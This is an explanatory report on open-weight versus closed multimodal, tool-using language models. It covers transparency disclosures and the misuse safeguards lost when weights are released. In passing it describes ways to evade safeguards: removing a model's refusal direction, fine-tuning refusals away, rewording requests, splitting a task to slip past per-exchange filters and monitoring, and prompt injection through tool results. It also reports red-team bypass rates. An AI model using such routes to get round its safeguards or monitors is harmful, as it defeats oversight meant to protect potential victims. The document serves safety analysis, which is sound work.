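# Open multimodal and tool-using language models: safety, transparency and responsible use compared with closed systems

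## What is an open multimodal, tool-using language model?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Many of the models in use in 2026 are multimodal, which means they also accept photographs and recorded speech. Many can also use tools, which means they can have other software run a search, edit a file or execute a program. Some developers keep the model on their own computers, and others reach it through an app or an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. These models, such as Anthropic's Claude, are called closed. Other developers release open models, publishing them as files that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and change.

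That choice settles much of what a developer can do later about misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that release runs in one direction: a company can open a closed model whenever it likes, and nobody can close an open one. (Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes open models itself and so has a stake in how people judge them.)

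Inkling, released on 15 July 2026 by Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, is a convenient example of an open multimodal, tool-using language model. It accepts text, images and audio, uses tools, and is available under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. The company offers Inkling as a base for others to customise, and sells a service called Tinker for doing so. It does not claim that Inkling is the strongest model available, open or closed.

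### Weights, training and fine-tuning

The files that people download consist mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Inkling has 975 billion of them. To produce text, the software that runs the model splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. In Inkling, these lists pass through 66 layers of arithmetic that use the weights to multiply and combine them. The last layer produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse some requests are both spread across the weights, rather than stored as individual facts or rules such as "decline this request", so a person who can change the weights can change either.

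Training sets these numbers. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, a program feeds the model data, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. Thinking Machines Lab did this over 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions.

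The habits come from post-training. For Inkling, the lab first trained the model on example answers written by other open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The lab ran more than 30 million attempts. Post-training also includes refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

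Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can do it. In one demonstration, the lab had Inkling retrain itself to avoid the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, including a scoring rule that gave ten points to an answer with no "e" and zero to any other. The score rose after 96 steps, which took about 27 minutes. The lab sells the service the job ran on, and the demonstration proves little about harder changes. Still, it illustrates how quickly one habit can be changed in a model built from trillions of tokens.

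Longer post-training can improve a model's abilities as well as change its habits. Z.ai reports in its model card (the short document that developers publish alongside a model), *GLM-5.3* (2026), that GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that all its gains came from post-training. The score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, rose from 46.2 to 66.9.

### How images and sound become input

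The layers of a language model do arithmetic on lists of numbers, and the arithmetic is the same whether or not a list represents a word. A multimodal model therefore needs one extra component, an encoder or something simpler, to turn a picture or recording into lists of the same length as those for text.

In Inkling this component is small. The model cuts an image into squares of 40 by 40 pixels, and a four-layer network merges the pixels of each square, step by step, into a single list of numbers. A picture 1,200 pixels wide and 800 high gives 30 × 20 = 600 squares. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), the model cuts sound into 100-millisecond slices, measures the strength of each band of pitch, and rounds each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels. Each level has its own learned list of numbers, and the model adds together the lists for a slice's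 measurements to represent that slice. Twenty minutes of speech, the longest recording the lab recommends, comes to 12,000 slices. Squares, slices and text tokens then pass through the same layers together, so the answer to a typed question about a photograph can draw on any part of the picture.

Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, sent the model Inkling a single request containing an image and an instruction to describe it. The image was Inkling's own drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. Inkling described the bicycle correctly but identified the bird as a stork or a seagull.

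Other developers use a separate, larger encoder. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* card lists a vision encoder of 401 million parameters in front of a main model of 2.8 trillion, so even this encoder makes up only about 0.014% of the whole. In both designs, these components are weights like any others and are included in the download.

The word "multimodal" does not specify which inputs a model accepts. Inkling's training data included video, but the lab lists only text, images and audio as inputs. Hugging Face found a path for video in the design but did not test how well it works. Inkling outputs only text. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 lists text and images in its summary, adds video elsewhere, and does not mention audio.

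### How a tool call works

A language model uses a tool, such as web search, by writing text that other software acts on. Suppose a user asks how many customers in a spreadsheet live in Lyon. Before the question reaches the model, the surrounding software adds a description of each available tool to the input, with its name, its purpose and the details it needs. In Z.ai's template for GLM-5.3, these descriptions are blocks of structured text between tags.

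Given the question and the tool descriptions, the model writes a request instead of an answer. The request names a tool, such as one that runs Python code, and includes the code to count the rows. The program that serves the model recognises the request by its format and passes it to the application, which runs the code. The application then adds the result, perhaps 212, to the conversation as text. The model reads the updated conversation and writes its answer, or another request if it needs one.

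An agent is a model that runs in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and choosing the next step, sometimes for hours. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software has to send it the earlier steps each time. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI requires developers to return the model's complete previous message, including its reasoning and tool requests.

Developers train models to use tools just as they train them in other skills. Thinking Machines Lab ran Inkling in many different agent programs and randomised the tools and their formats so that the model would not depend on any particular set. Inkling can also use Python to crop and enlarge an image, which gives it a new image to examine.

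This arrangement affects safety in two ways. First, a model's access depends on which tools have been connected by the deployer, the person or organisation running it in a product. The same weights can run in a chat window or with full access to a company's files. Second, the model receives tool results in the same stream of text as the user's own words. This makes prompt injection possible, where a model follows instructions that someone has planted in a web page or document.

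### Parts of a working system, and degrees of openness

A product built on such a model needs the model's weights (including its image and audio components), a program to run them, and software to carry out tool calls. It often also has a guard model, a separate classifier that screens inputs or outputs. The training data and training code are needed to rebuild the model or trace where a behaviour came from, but not to run it.

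An open release usually includes the model's weights and leaves the rest to others. Inkling's download contains the weights, while independent open-source projects such as vLLM and SGLang supply the programs for running them. The deployer must add any tools or guard model. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) recommends adding a guard model and names Llama Guard as compatible. The company has not released the training data, and says only in general terms that it came from public sources, third parties and synthetic generation. Some developers provide more. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open with code for running the model efficiently and support for fine-tuning it. Moonshot AI recommends using Kimi K3 with its own agent program, Kimi Code.

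Language models can be closed, open-weight or fully open. The public can use a closed model only through a hosted service. An open-weight model has weights that the public can download, whatever else the developer withholds. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), who helped build Olmo, classifies it as fully open, along with EleutherAI's Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM. Olmo comes from the research institute Ai2. Some releases fall between open-weight and fully open. For example, NVIDIA publishes a good amount of the training data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it.

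People use the term "open source" more loosely. Lambert reserves it for models that come with data and code. Moonshot AI applies it to Kimi K3, which comes without its training data and under a licence that requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement first. Tse and colleagues observe that most of the frontier models people call open source are really open-weight.

Two documents try to define what makes an AI system open, and they take different approaches. The first is the Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. It sets a single group of requirements that a system either meets or doesn't. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must publish the weights, the code for training and running it, and a description of the training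 data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to publish the data itself.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, from the same year, sorts releases into three classes. The lowest requires the weights and documentation, the middle one adds the code, and the highest adds the training data. Openness is a spectrum in this framework. Tse and colleagues write that the same is true of the definition, but that hardly seems right, since a system either meets the definition or fails it. A developer who publishes the weights, the code and a thorough account of the data, but not the data itself, can meet the definition and still reach only the framework's middle class.

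Inkling is an open-weight model that does not meet the definition. Its licence grants the freedoms, but no one could build an equivalent system from a few general sentences about sources.

### Who can run a model of this size?

Anyone may run Inkling, but few people own a machine with enough memory. To run at a useful speed, the model needs its weights held in the memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. The memory required, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 16 bits, the higher of the two precisions in which the lab distributes Inkling, its 975 billion weights take up 2 bytes each, or 1,950 GB in total. Rounding the weights loses some accuracy but reduces the total to 975 GB at 8 bits per weight, or about 488 GB at 4 bits.

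The lab's minimums are higher, at 2 TB for the 16-bit version and 600 GB for the 4-bit one. A running model needs memory beyond its weights, mainly for intermediate results on everything it has read so far. Meeting even the smaller minimum takes four of NVIDIA's B300 processors or eight of its H200s, which are data-centre parts. A good home graphics card has a few tens of gigabytes of memory.

The lab also describes Inkling as having 41 billion "active" parameters, which can mislead. Inkling is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 256 small subnetworks called experts. For each token, a router selects 6 experts to run alongside 2 that always run, so each token uses only about 4% of the model's weights. This reduces computation, and therefore time and electricity, but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them must stay loaded.

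So the people who can run the full model themselves are companies, well-equipped universities and cloud providers. Everyone else has three ways around the problem:

- **Rent access.** Firms such as Together AI, Fireworks and Databricks host Inkling and sell access through an API. To the user this feels much like a closed model, except that the user can choose between hosts or move to private hardware later.
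- **Compress further.** The company Unsloth has squeezed Inkling to about 1 bit per weight. The result is 86% smaller, which works out at roughly 270 GB, and keeps about 74% of the original's accuracy by the measure that Hugging Face quotes.
- **Use a smaller model.** Inkling-Small has 276 billion parameters and at 4 bits fits on a single B300. Hugging Face rents out a ready-made set-up for it at $22 an hour. Meta's Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face (2026) presents as a model for local use, has 30 billion parameters and needs only about 15 GB for its weights at 4 bits.

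Tse and colleagues infer from the hardware barrier that mostly well-resourced actors could misuse the largest open models. Hourly rental already weakens that inference, and desktop computers are becoming able to run larger models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, as running on Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio, a desktop computer. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 408 GB. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is too large for such a machine, at about 1,400 GB even in the 4-bit form in which it is distributed.

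### The main open families in late 2026

Openness, multimodality and tool use are separate properties. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) ranks GLM-5.3 level with Kimi K3 at the top of open-weight models on a composite index of intelligence tests, and GLM-5.3 supports tool calls, but it accepts only text. Muse Spark Open accepts four kinds of input, according to gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026). Qwen is a large family whose models accept different inputs. Thinking Machines Lab, for instance, compared Inkling with one Qwen model, Qwen3-Omni, on both audio and vision tests.

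| Model or family | Developer | Inputs | Tool use | What the public can download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | Text, images, audio | Yes | Weights (Apache 2.0) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Text, images, video | Yes | Weights (own licence) |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Text | Yes | Weights (own licence) |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | Text, images, video, audio | Yes | Weights (own licence) |
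| Qwen | Alibaba | Differs by model; Qwen3-Omni takes images and audio | – | Weights (Apache 2.0) |
| Gemma 4 | Google | – | – | Weights (Apache 2.0) |
| Olmo | Ai2 | – | – | Weights, training data and training code |

The last three rows rely mainly on Lambert's lecture, which covers release terms but not inputs or tool use, so those entries are dashes. A specific model's card is a better guide than its family name. Of the seven, only Olmo is fully open. Outsiders can run the other six and examine every weight, but they have to rely on the developer's account of what went into training them.

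## What can outsiders find out about open and closed models?

Transparency can mean access to the model itself or disclosure of how the developer made and tested it. A developer can offer either one without the other. Meta let the public download the weights of Llama 4, its flagship in 2025, but published no technical report on it, as Stanford University (2025) noted. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, does not release the weights of its Palmyra X5, but it ranked second of 13 developers in that year's main comparison of what companies disclose.

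### What access to the weights allows

People who use a model through an API can see its inputs and outputs, while those who have the weights can also examine the computation in between. They can record the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, compare them across thousands of requests, and alter them partway through the computation to see how the answer changes. Researchers call this white-box access.

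One well-known finding depended on access to open weights. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in language models depends largely on a single "direction", meaning one fixed pattern of change across the lists of numbers a model computes internally. Although developers train models to refuse using examples from many different subjects, a model largely stops refusing when that one pattern is removed. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites this result alongside another from 2024, that refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. The company argues that people know how shallow refusals are only because researchers could study open weights. It sells a service for customising open models, so it gains if readers accept the argument, but the argument seems right, at least about outsiders. A closed developer's own staff could run the same experiment,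 but nobody else could check it.

White-box access also lets outsiders test a model after fine-tuning. This matters because anyone can retrain an open model, and its behaviour at release may not show what it will do afterwards. Outsiders can train the model to stop refusing requests, then measure what it will do. Thinking Machines Lab ran such a test on Inkling before releasing it, and others can repeat it. Services such as the company's Tinker offer something between open and closed access. Customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's machines, while the provider monitors their use and can cut them off.

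Researchers can repeat a test most reliably when they run their own copy of an open model. The downloaded file doesn't change, so they can run the same test on exactly the same model years later. A developer can alter or retire a hosted model at any time, and in 2025 six of the 13 companies in the comparison had published no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. A hosting firm may also have altered an open model by rounding its weights to save memory.

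Outsiders sometimes find a model's odd behaviour first, then need access to its internals to explain it. Ai2's *What a crowdsourced game revealed about steering Olmo 3* describes a game whose players exploited unexpected behaviours in the model to break tests of how prosocial it was. Access to the model's internals helped researchers work out why the tests broke.

A closed developer could give selected researchers the same access without publishing anything, and Thinking Machines recommends this as one stage on the way to release. It is hard to know how often this happens, because only two of the 13 companies, Amazon and IBM, disclosed whether they gave outsiders specialised access and to roughly how many. Five offered researchers free API credits, which pay for more queries but don't give deeper access to the model.

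### What the weights don't show

Nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights which documents the developer trained it on or which examples led to a particular behavior.

Work on Ai2's fully open Olmo suggests how useful the missing material is. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by one of the model's developers, the release includes the data, code, training logs, a technical report and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

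Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, used this material to trace a safety problem in Olmo 3 partly to its training data. Olmo 3 goes through preference training late in its development, learning from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. According to Ai2, this step improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, for instance when someone asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual pairs in which the preferred answer leaned towards complying and the rejected one towards declining. Its researchers then tested targeted changes intended to reverse the increase in harmful compliance while keeping the improved abilities.

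Their method also turned up things no one was looking for. Preference training had made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. That is harmless, but no safety team would have written a test for it, and it's reasonable to suppose that less harmless habits slip through the same way. With the final weights alone, Goodfire could have measured how readily Olmo complied. It could not have found the pairs responsible. (Ai2 published this account to show the value of its own releases, and Goodfire has an interest in its own method.)

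Riedl (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used the same openness to study where a model's abilities come from. The method estimates how strongly each training document influences the test answers of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Scores for single documents were too noisy to use, so Riedl added them up within 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 formats and 24 topics. Questions about social situations and questions about science drew on clearly different parts of the data. As a check, Riedl made the model forget high-scoring topics, such as literature for social reasoning. Its performance on the matching test fell further than when it forgot randomly chosen material within the same topics. Riedl calls this only partial evidence of cause, which seems fair.

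Some questions about a model are hard to answer even with its training data. Ai2 offers a tool called OlmoTrace that links a model's answer to training documents. When Willison asked the model for his own biography, it falsely gave him a job at Anthropic, and none of the documents OlmoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. The tool appears to match phrases, so a document it highlights may not have influenced the answer.

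What researchers learn from Olmo 3 may not carry over to much larger models. The larger Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of Inkling's total. Fully open models that accept images are smaller still. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) announced an Ai2 family that takes images and video, with open weights, data and code. The larger version has about 8 billion parameters. According to 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026), the training code was not yet available a day later. Ai2 made its five Olmicro models smaller on purpose, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. It released them with checkpoints from throughout training so that researchers can watch abilities develop.

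### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Writer's high score comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities began in 2023. ("Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 cover the model's properties, risks and release, and 36 cover its use afterwards.

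Seven companies wrote their own reports. The team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic, from public sources, with help from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4. Team members reviewed the agent's findings. Two people then independently scored each company on each indicator, agreeing 89% of the time. Companies could contest the results, and their challenges raised the average score by almost 10 points.

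The final average was 41 out of 100. The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50, and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. Three companies account for all of that gap, so it isn't clear evidence in favour of openness. IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66 with open models, and Writer scored 72 with a closed one. Without those three, the remaining open developers (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) and the seven remaining closed ones both average about 30.

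IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that this explains their high scores, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on the model's risks and wants to know what is in it. Amazon fits this explanation less well, since it is in the same group but scored only 39. Effort also matters, as the companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others 25. Some of that gap must be selection, because companies that want to disclose little have little reason to take part. Some also comes from the method, which lets companies earn points for new information in their reports.

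The totals also hide a difference in what companies disclose. These are the percentages of indicators met by six of the best-known developers:

| Topic | DeepSeek-R1 (open) | Alibaba Qwen 3 (open) | Meta Llama 4 (open) | Anthropic Claude 4 (closed) | OpenAI o3 (closed) | Google Gemini 2.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the developer acquired data | 17 | 17 | 33 | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Computing power | 44 | 11 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
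| Basic facts about the model | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Safeguards in the model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 | 0 | 29 | 57 | 71 | 43 |

The open developers disclosed more about their models' design, partly because releasing the model files reveals much of it. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about risks and safeguards. Only four of the 13 companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, IBM and AI21 Labs) tested their models for risks before release and published the results with the models. Outsiders could examine Llama 4's files to learn how it worked, but they had much less information about what Meta had found when it looked for dangers.

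None of the 13 disclosed how much of the material in their ability tests was also in the training data. This makes every published score less reliable, because a model can do well on questions it was trained on.

The index awards points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports a fall of 17 points from the year before, but 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only 9 were unchanged, so part of the fall reflects a harder test. Participation also fell, from 74% of the companies the team approached to 30%. Of the five open flagship models, only Llama 4 accepted anything besides text, so the index is of limited use for judging open multimodal models.

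Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviewed 13 organisations, warns that developers increasingly share information privately and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this. Private disclosure may help regulators, but it doesn't help independent researchers or small deployers.

### What do the documents contain?

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling with three documents about how it made the model, none of them long. Willison found the model card much shorter than those of other American labs and saw almost nothing of interest in the data note, *Training Data Documentation*. The note describes the company's general practice rather than Inkling specifically, in terms such as "trillions of tokens".

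The most informative of the three is Thinking Machines' *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), which follows a template for a summary that EU law requires. The company ticked the top size band for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It named one dataset, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In the field for the most relevant web domains, it listed only subject areas. In the field for the models that had generated its synthetic data, it wrote only that it had used internal and third-party models. Kimi K2.5 was one of them, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on the day of release. A reader who relied on the official form would have missed this, though the company was not hiding it.

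In the card, Thinking Machines Lab gives its model's scores on two public refusal tests beside those of eight other models. For chemical, biological and cyber risks, it gives conclusions without figures. The card mentions outside testing but doesn't name the testers, whom *A Safe Path to Open Weights* lists as Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. Neither document gives the testers' results as numbers.

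The table below compares Inkling's documents with the disclosures for three other models. The entries for DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 follow the scoring by Wan and colleagues. Both models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

| | Inkling (open-weight) | Olmo 3 (fully open) | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | Claude 4 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Size bands, broad categories, one named dataset | The data itself, down to single preference pairs | Total size, but not languages or subjects | Some detail on how Anthropic acquired it, but not size, languages or subjects |
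| Safety tests | Scores on two refusal tests; conclusions only for dangerous abilities | Public test suite for abilities; outsiders have tested refusals | No risk results at release | Risk results at release, which outsiders cannot reproduce |
| Outside testers | Four, named in a separate post | Anyone, Goodfire among them | None named | Named |
| Known failures | Sometimes complies with role-play or indirect requests on harmful topics; weaker in long conversations | More compliant with harmful requests after preference training | Met none of 7 indicators on flaws, incidents and feedback | Met 4 of the same 7 |

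Access to a model's weights can make up for some of what its developer leaves out. Inkling's card is short, but anyone with the hardware can rerun the refusal tests on its weights and check the scores. Anthropic published more about Claude 4's risks, but readers had to take more of it on trust. Access to weights can't replace information about training data, and Ai2's *Olmo 3* discloses far more of that than the other three.

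### Does more scrutiny make a model safer?

Supporters of open models often argue that openness makes them safer, because more people can look for flaws. Tse and colleagues make a version of this case, pointing out that outsiders can check a developer's claims against a model's behaviour, and that people testing an open model's defences can use the same tools as a real attacker.

Outsiders clearly do find flaws. Besides the cases above, Ai2 credits independent researchers with using its open materials to uncover gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text. But none of these cases compares open models with closed ones, so they don't establish that a larger share of an open model's flaws comes to light. The most impressive of them also needed Olmo's data, so a developer that releases only weights, as most do, can't expect the same benefit. Knowledge of a flaw also helps attackers.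 When researchers discovered the single refusal direction, defenders and attackers alike learned that refusals were fragile.

The argument works only if people also fix the flaws they find and the fixes reach the copies in use. A closed developer can replace the model on its own servers, so every user gets the new version. With open weights, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, an update helps only if downstream developers choose to adopt it. Each host and deployer has to hear about the new version, test it and switch. Anyone who has fine-tuned the old version has a separate set of weights, and must either repeat the fine-tuning on the new version or keep the flaw. If many products use the same few base models, they may all fail in the same way in the meantime.

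Finding a flaw in an open model does more good when the people using the model want it fixed. If a model gives wrong answers about medicines, the people who deploy it want the correction, though they may install it late or not notice it, as with ordinary software. They may also be able to fix the problem themselves by fine-tuning their copy. If the flaw is that the model helps with something harmful, the people who want that help will keep the old version. The case for scrutiny is therefore fairly strong for errors and biases but much weaker for deliberate misuse, where finding a flaw mostly helps developers improve the next model.

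Closed developers can force a fix, but they first have to learn about the flaw and decide to act. On average, the 13 companies met only 43% of the indicators on monitoring after release, which include whether a company gives outsiders a clear way to report flaws and states its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers. xAI and Midjourney, both closed, met none. Once the old version of a closed model is gone, outsiders also have trouble telling whether a fix worked or what else it changed. With an open model, they can keep both versions and compare them, as Goodfire did with its altered models and Ai2's official checkpoints.

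## Which safeguards does a developer lose by releasing the weights?

A closed developer runs the model itself, so it can replace a flawed model for every user at once. It also has controls that act before the model receives a request, while it writes the answer, or weeks later. Nearly all of these controls are on the developer's servers, so they aren't included when someone downloads the weights.

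### One request through a closed service

Suppose someone asks a model to turn a known flaw in a hospital's booking software into a working attack. On a closed service, this person first needs an account. An email address and a payment card may be enough for ordinary use, but a provider can ask for more before it allows riskier work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which gives security professionals access with looser filters, requires individual applicants to show a government photo ID and may ask them for a live selfie. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares this to the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities.

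An identity check adds information that the request doesn't contain. The hospital's own security testers might send the same words as the attacker, and no filter that reads only the words could tell them apart. The check does little against someone with a clean record or a stolen account.

The request then reaches an input classifier, a guard model that scans it before the main model answers. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic added real-time classifiers with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Because the classifier is separate, wording that gets the main model to comply may still trigger it. The developer can also update the classifier without retraining the main model.

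If the request gets through, the model may still decline it because of its refusal training. The model processes the whole conversation, including any files it has opened as an agent, so it can respond to a purpose that becomes clear only partway through a task. It can also refuse requests that nobody thought to write a filter for. But users can sometimes get past a refusal by rewording the request.

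An output classifier checks what the model writes, which helps when the request reveals little about whether the output will be harmful. For example, a request to finish a half-written program may look routine even though the finished program is clearly malicious.

These filters mostly judge one exchange at a time. An attacker who spreads a task over a week of harmless-looking questions may pass every filter, but usage monitoring can reveal the pattern from the account's stored history. In Anthropic's program, automated systems flag suspicious activity and, by default, people review the flags. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points to Anthropic's published accounts of attackers using its models, including one on an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. Outsiders know about such cases largely because the provider could see them. However, monitoring often finds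 misuse only after some of it has happened.

The provider can then ban the account, which blocks further requests from it but doesn't undo the answers already given. The ban also fails if the attacker can return under another name, so its effectiveness depends on the provider's account checks.

The developer can then use what it learned to improve the classifiers or retrain the model, which also stops people who have heard of the trick but not yet tried it.

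As a last resort, the developer of a closed model can withdraw it. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then its newest models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). The White House had ordered a ban on their use by foreign nationals, inside or outside the US, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for all users. The cause was a government directive rather than a discovered attack, but the case shows that a developer can withdraw a closed model within days. The drawback is that security teams that relied on the models lost them too.

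### The same request on a downloaded copy

If an attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private or rented machines, the developer has no account to check and no record of the requests. No classifier runs unless the attacker installs one. Nobody can ban the attacker or make them install updates.

The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which is part of the weights. The model may well refuse a request at first, but an attacker can reword it as many times as they like without anyone noticing, or fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says the model appeared potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against prompts designed to get round its safeguards. CAISI adds that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards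 however well those safeguards resist such prompts.

The developer can't withdraw the model either, because existing copies would keep working after its page was deleted. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* shows about 410,000 downloads in one month, along with 37 compressed and 3 fine-tuned versions made from it. Downloads overstate the number of people who downloaded the model, because one company's servers may fetch the same file many times.

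A downloaded model can still run with safeguards. If a hospital downloads a model and offers it to staff, the hospital can require logins, add a guard model, keep records and suspend users. It takes on the developer's role, and its controls may work well against a misbehaving employee, but they fail when the person running the copy wants to misuse it.

### When the developer hosts its own open model

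Many developers of open-weight models also sell access to them through their own service. Z.ai does this with GLM-5.3, whose weights it withheld for two weeks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said when it announced the model on 14 August 2026 that the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed more testing and stronger controls before the company released the weights. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. The business news site KrASIA reports that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for these partners and for verified users.

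*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) summarises three layers of protection that Z.ai described: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. On Z.ai's service, the hospital attacker would face all three, and Z.ai could close the account. Only the training is in the weights, which KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* says were released on 28 August. From then on, an attacker blocked by the service could download the model instead. In the post that Axios describes, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people use or modify the model after the release.

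Hosted controls still have some value. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for running GLM-5.3 at 217 GB, so many people will use a hosted service, where screening can stop careless or casual misuse. But a determined attacker with enough money can go elsewhere. The controls may also be weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, though they work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.

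| Control | Closed service | Open model hosted by its developer | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Yes | Yes, but a rejected user can download the model | None by the developer |
| Input and output classifiers | Yes | Yes | Only if whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Refusal training | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone removes it |
| Usage monitoring | Yes | Yes, on the developer's service only | None by the developer |
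| Bans | Yes | Yes, but a banned user can download the model | No |
| Later fixes | Reach every user | Reach every user of the service | Only if whoever runs the copy installs them |
| Withdrawal | Yes | The service only | No |

### Vetted access

The same request can be harmful from one person and useful from another. A hospital's security testers need to know whether a flaw in its booking software can be exploited, and a filter strict enough to stop an attacker will probably stop them too. A provider that controls access can offer a capable model only to people it has checked.

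Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is an example of a developer restricting access to a model. In April 2026, Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

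Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Glasswing participants, who would then pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Glasswing was therefore both a safety measure and an early market for an expensive product.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. The company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Checking the reports, telling the maintainers and getting repairs installed now took longer than finding the flaws, so the number found is a poor guide to the number fixed.

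Anthropic also predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later, and Fasano and colleagues treat it as one of these models. They estimate that defenders had a head start of under five months before such a model was free to download. Z.ai's own figures suggest that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up. It scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from real flaws, while Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 78.0.

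In October 2026 Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
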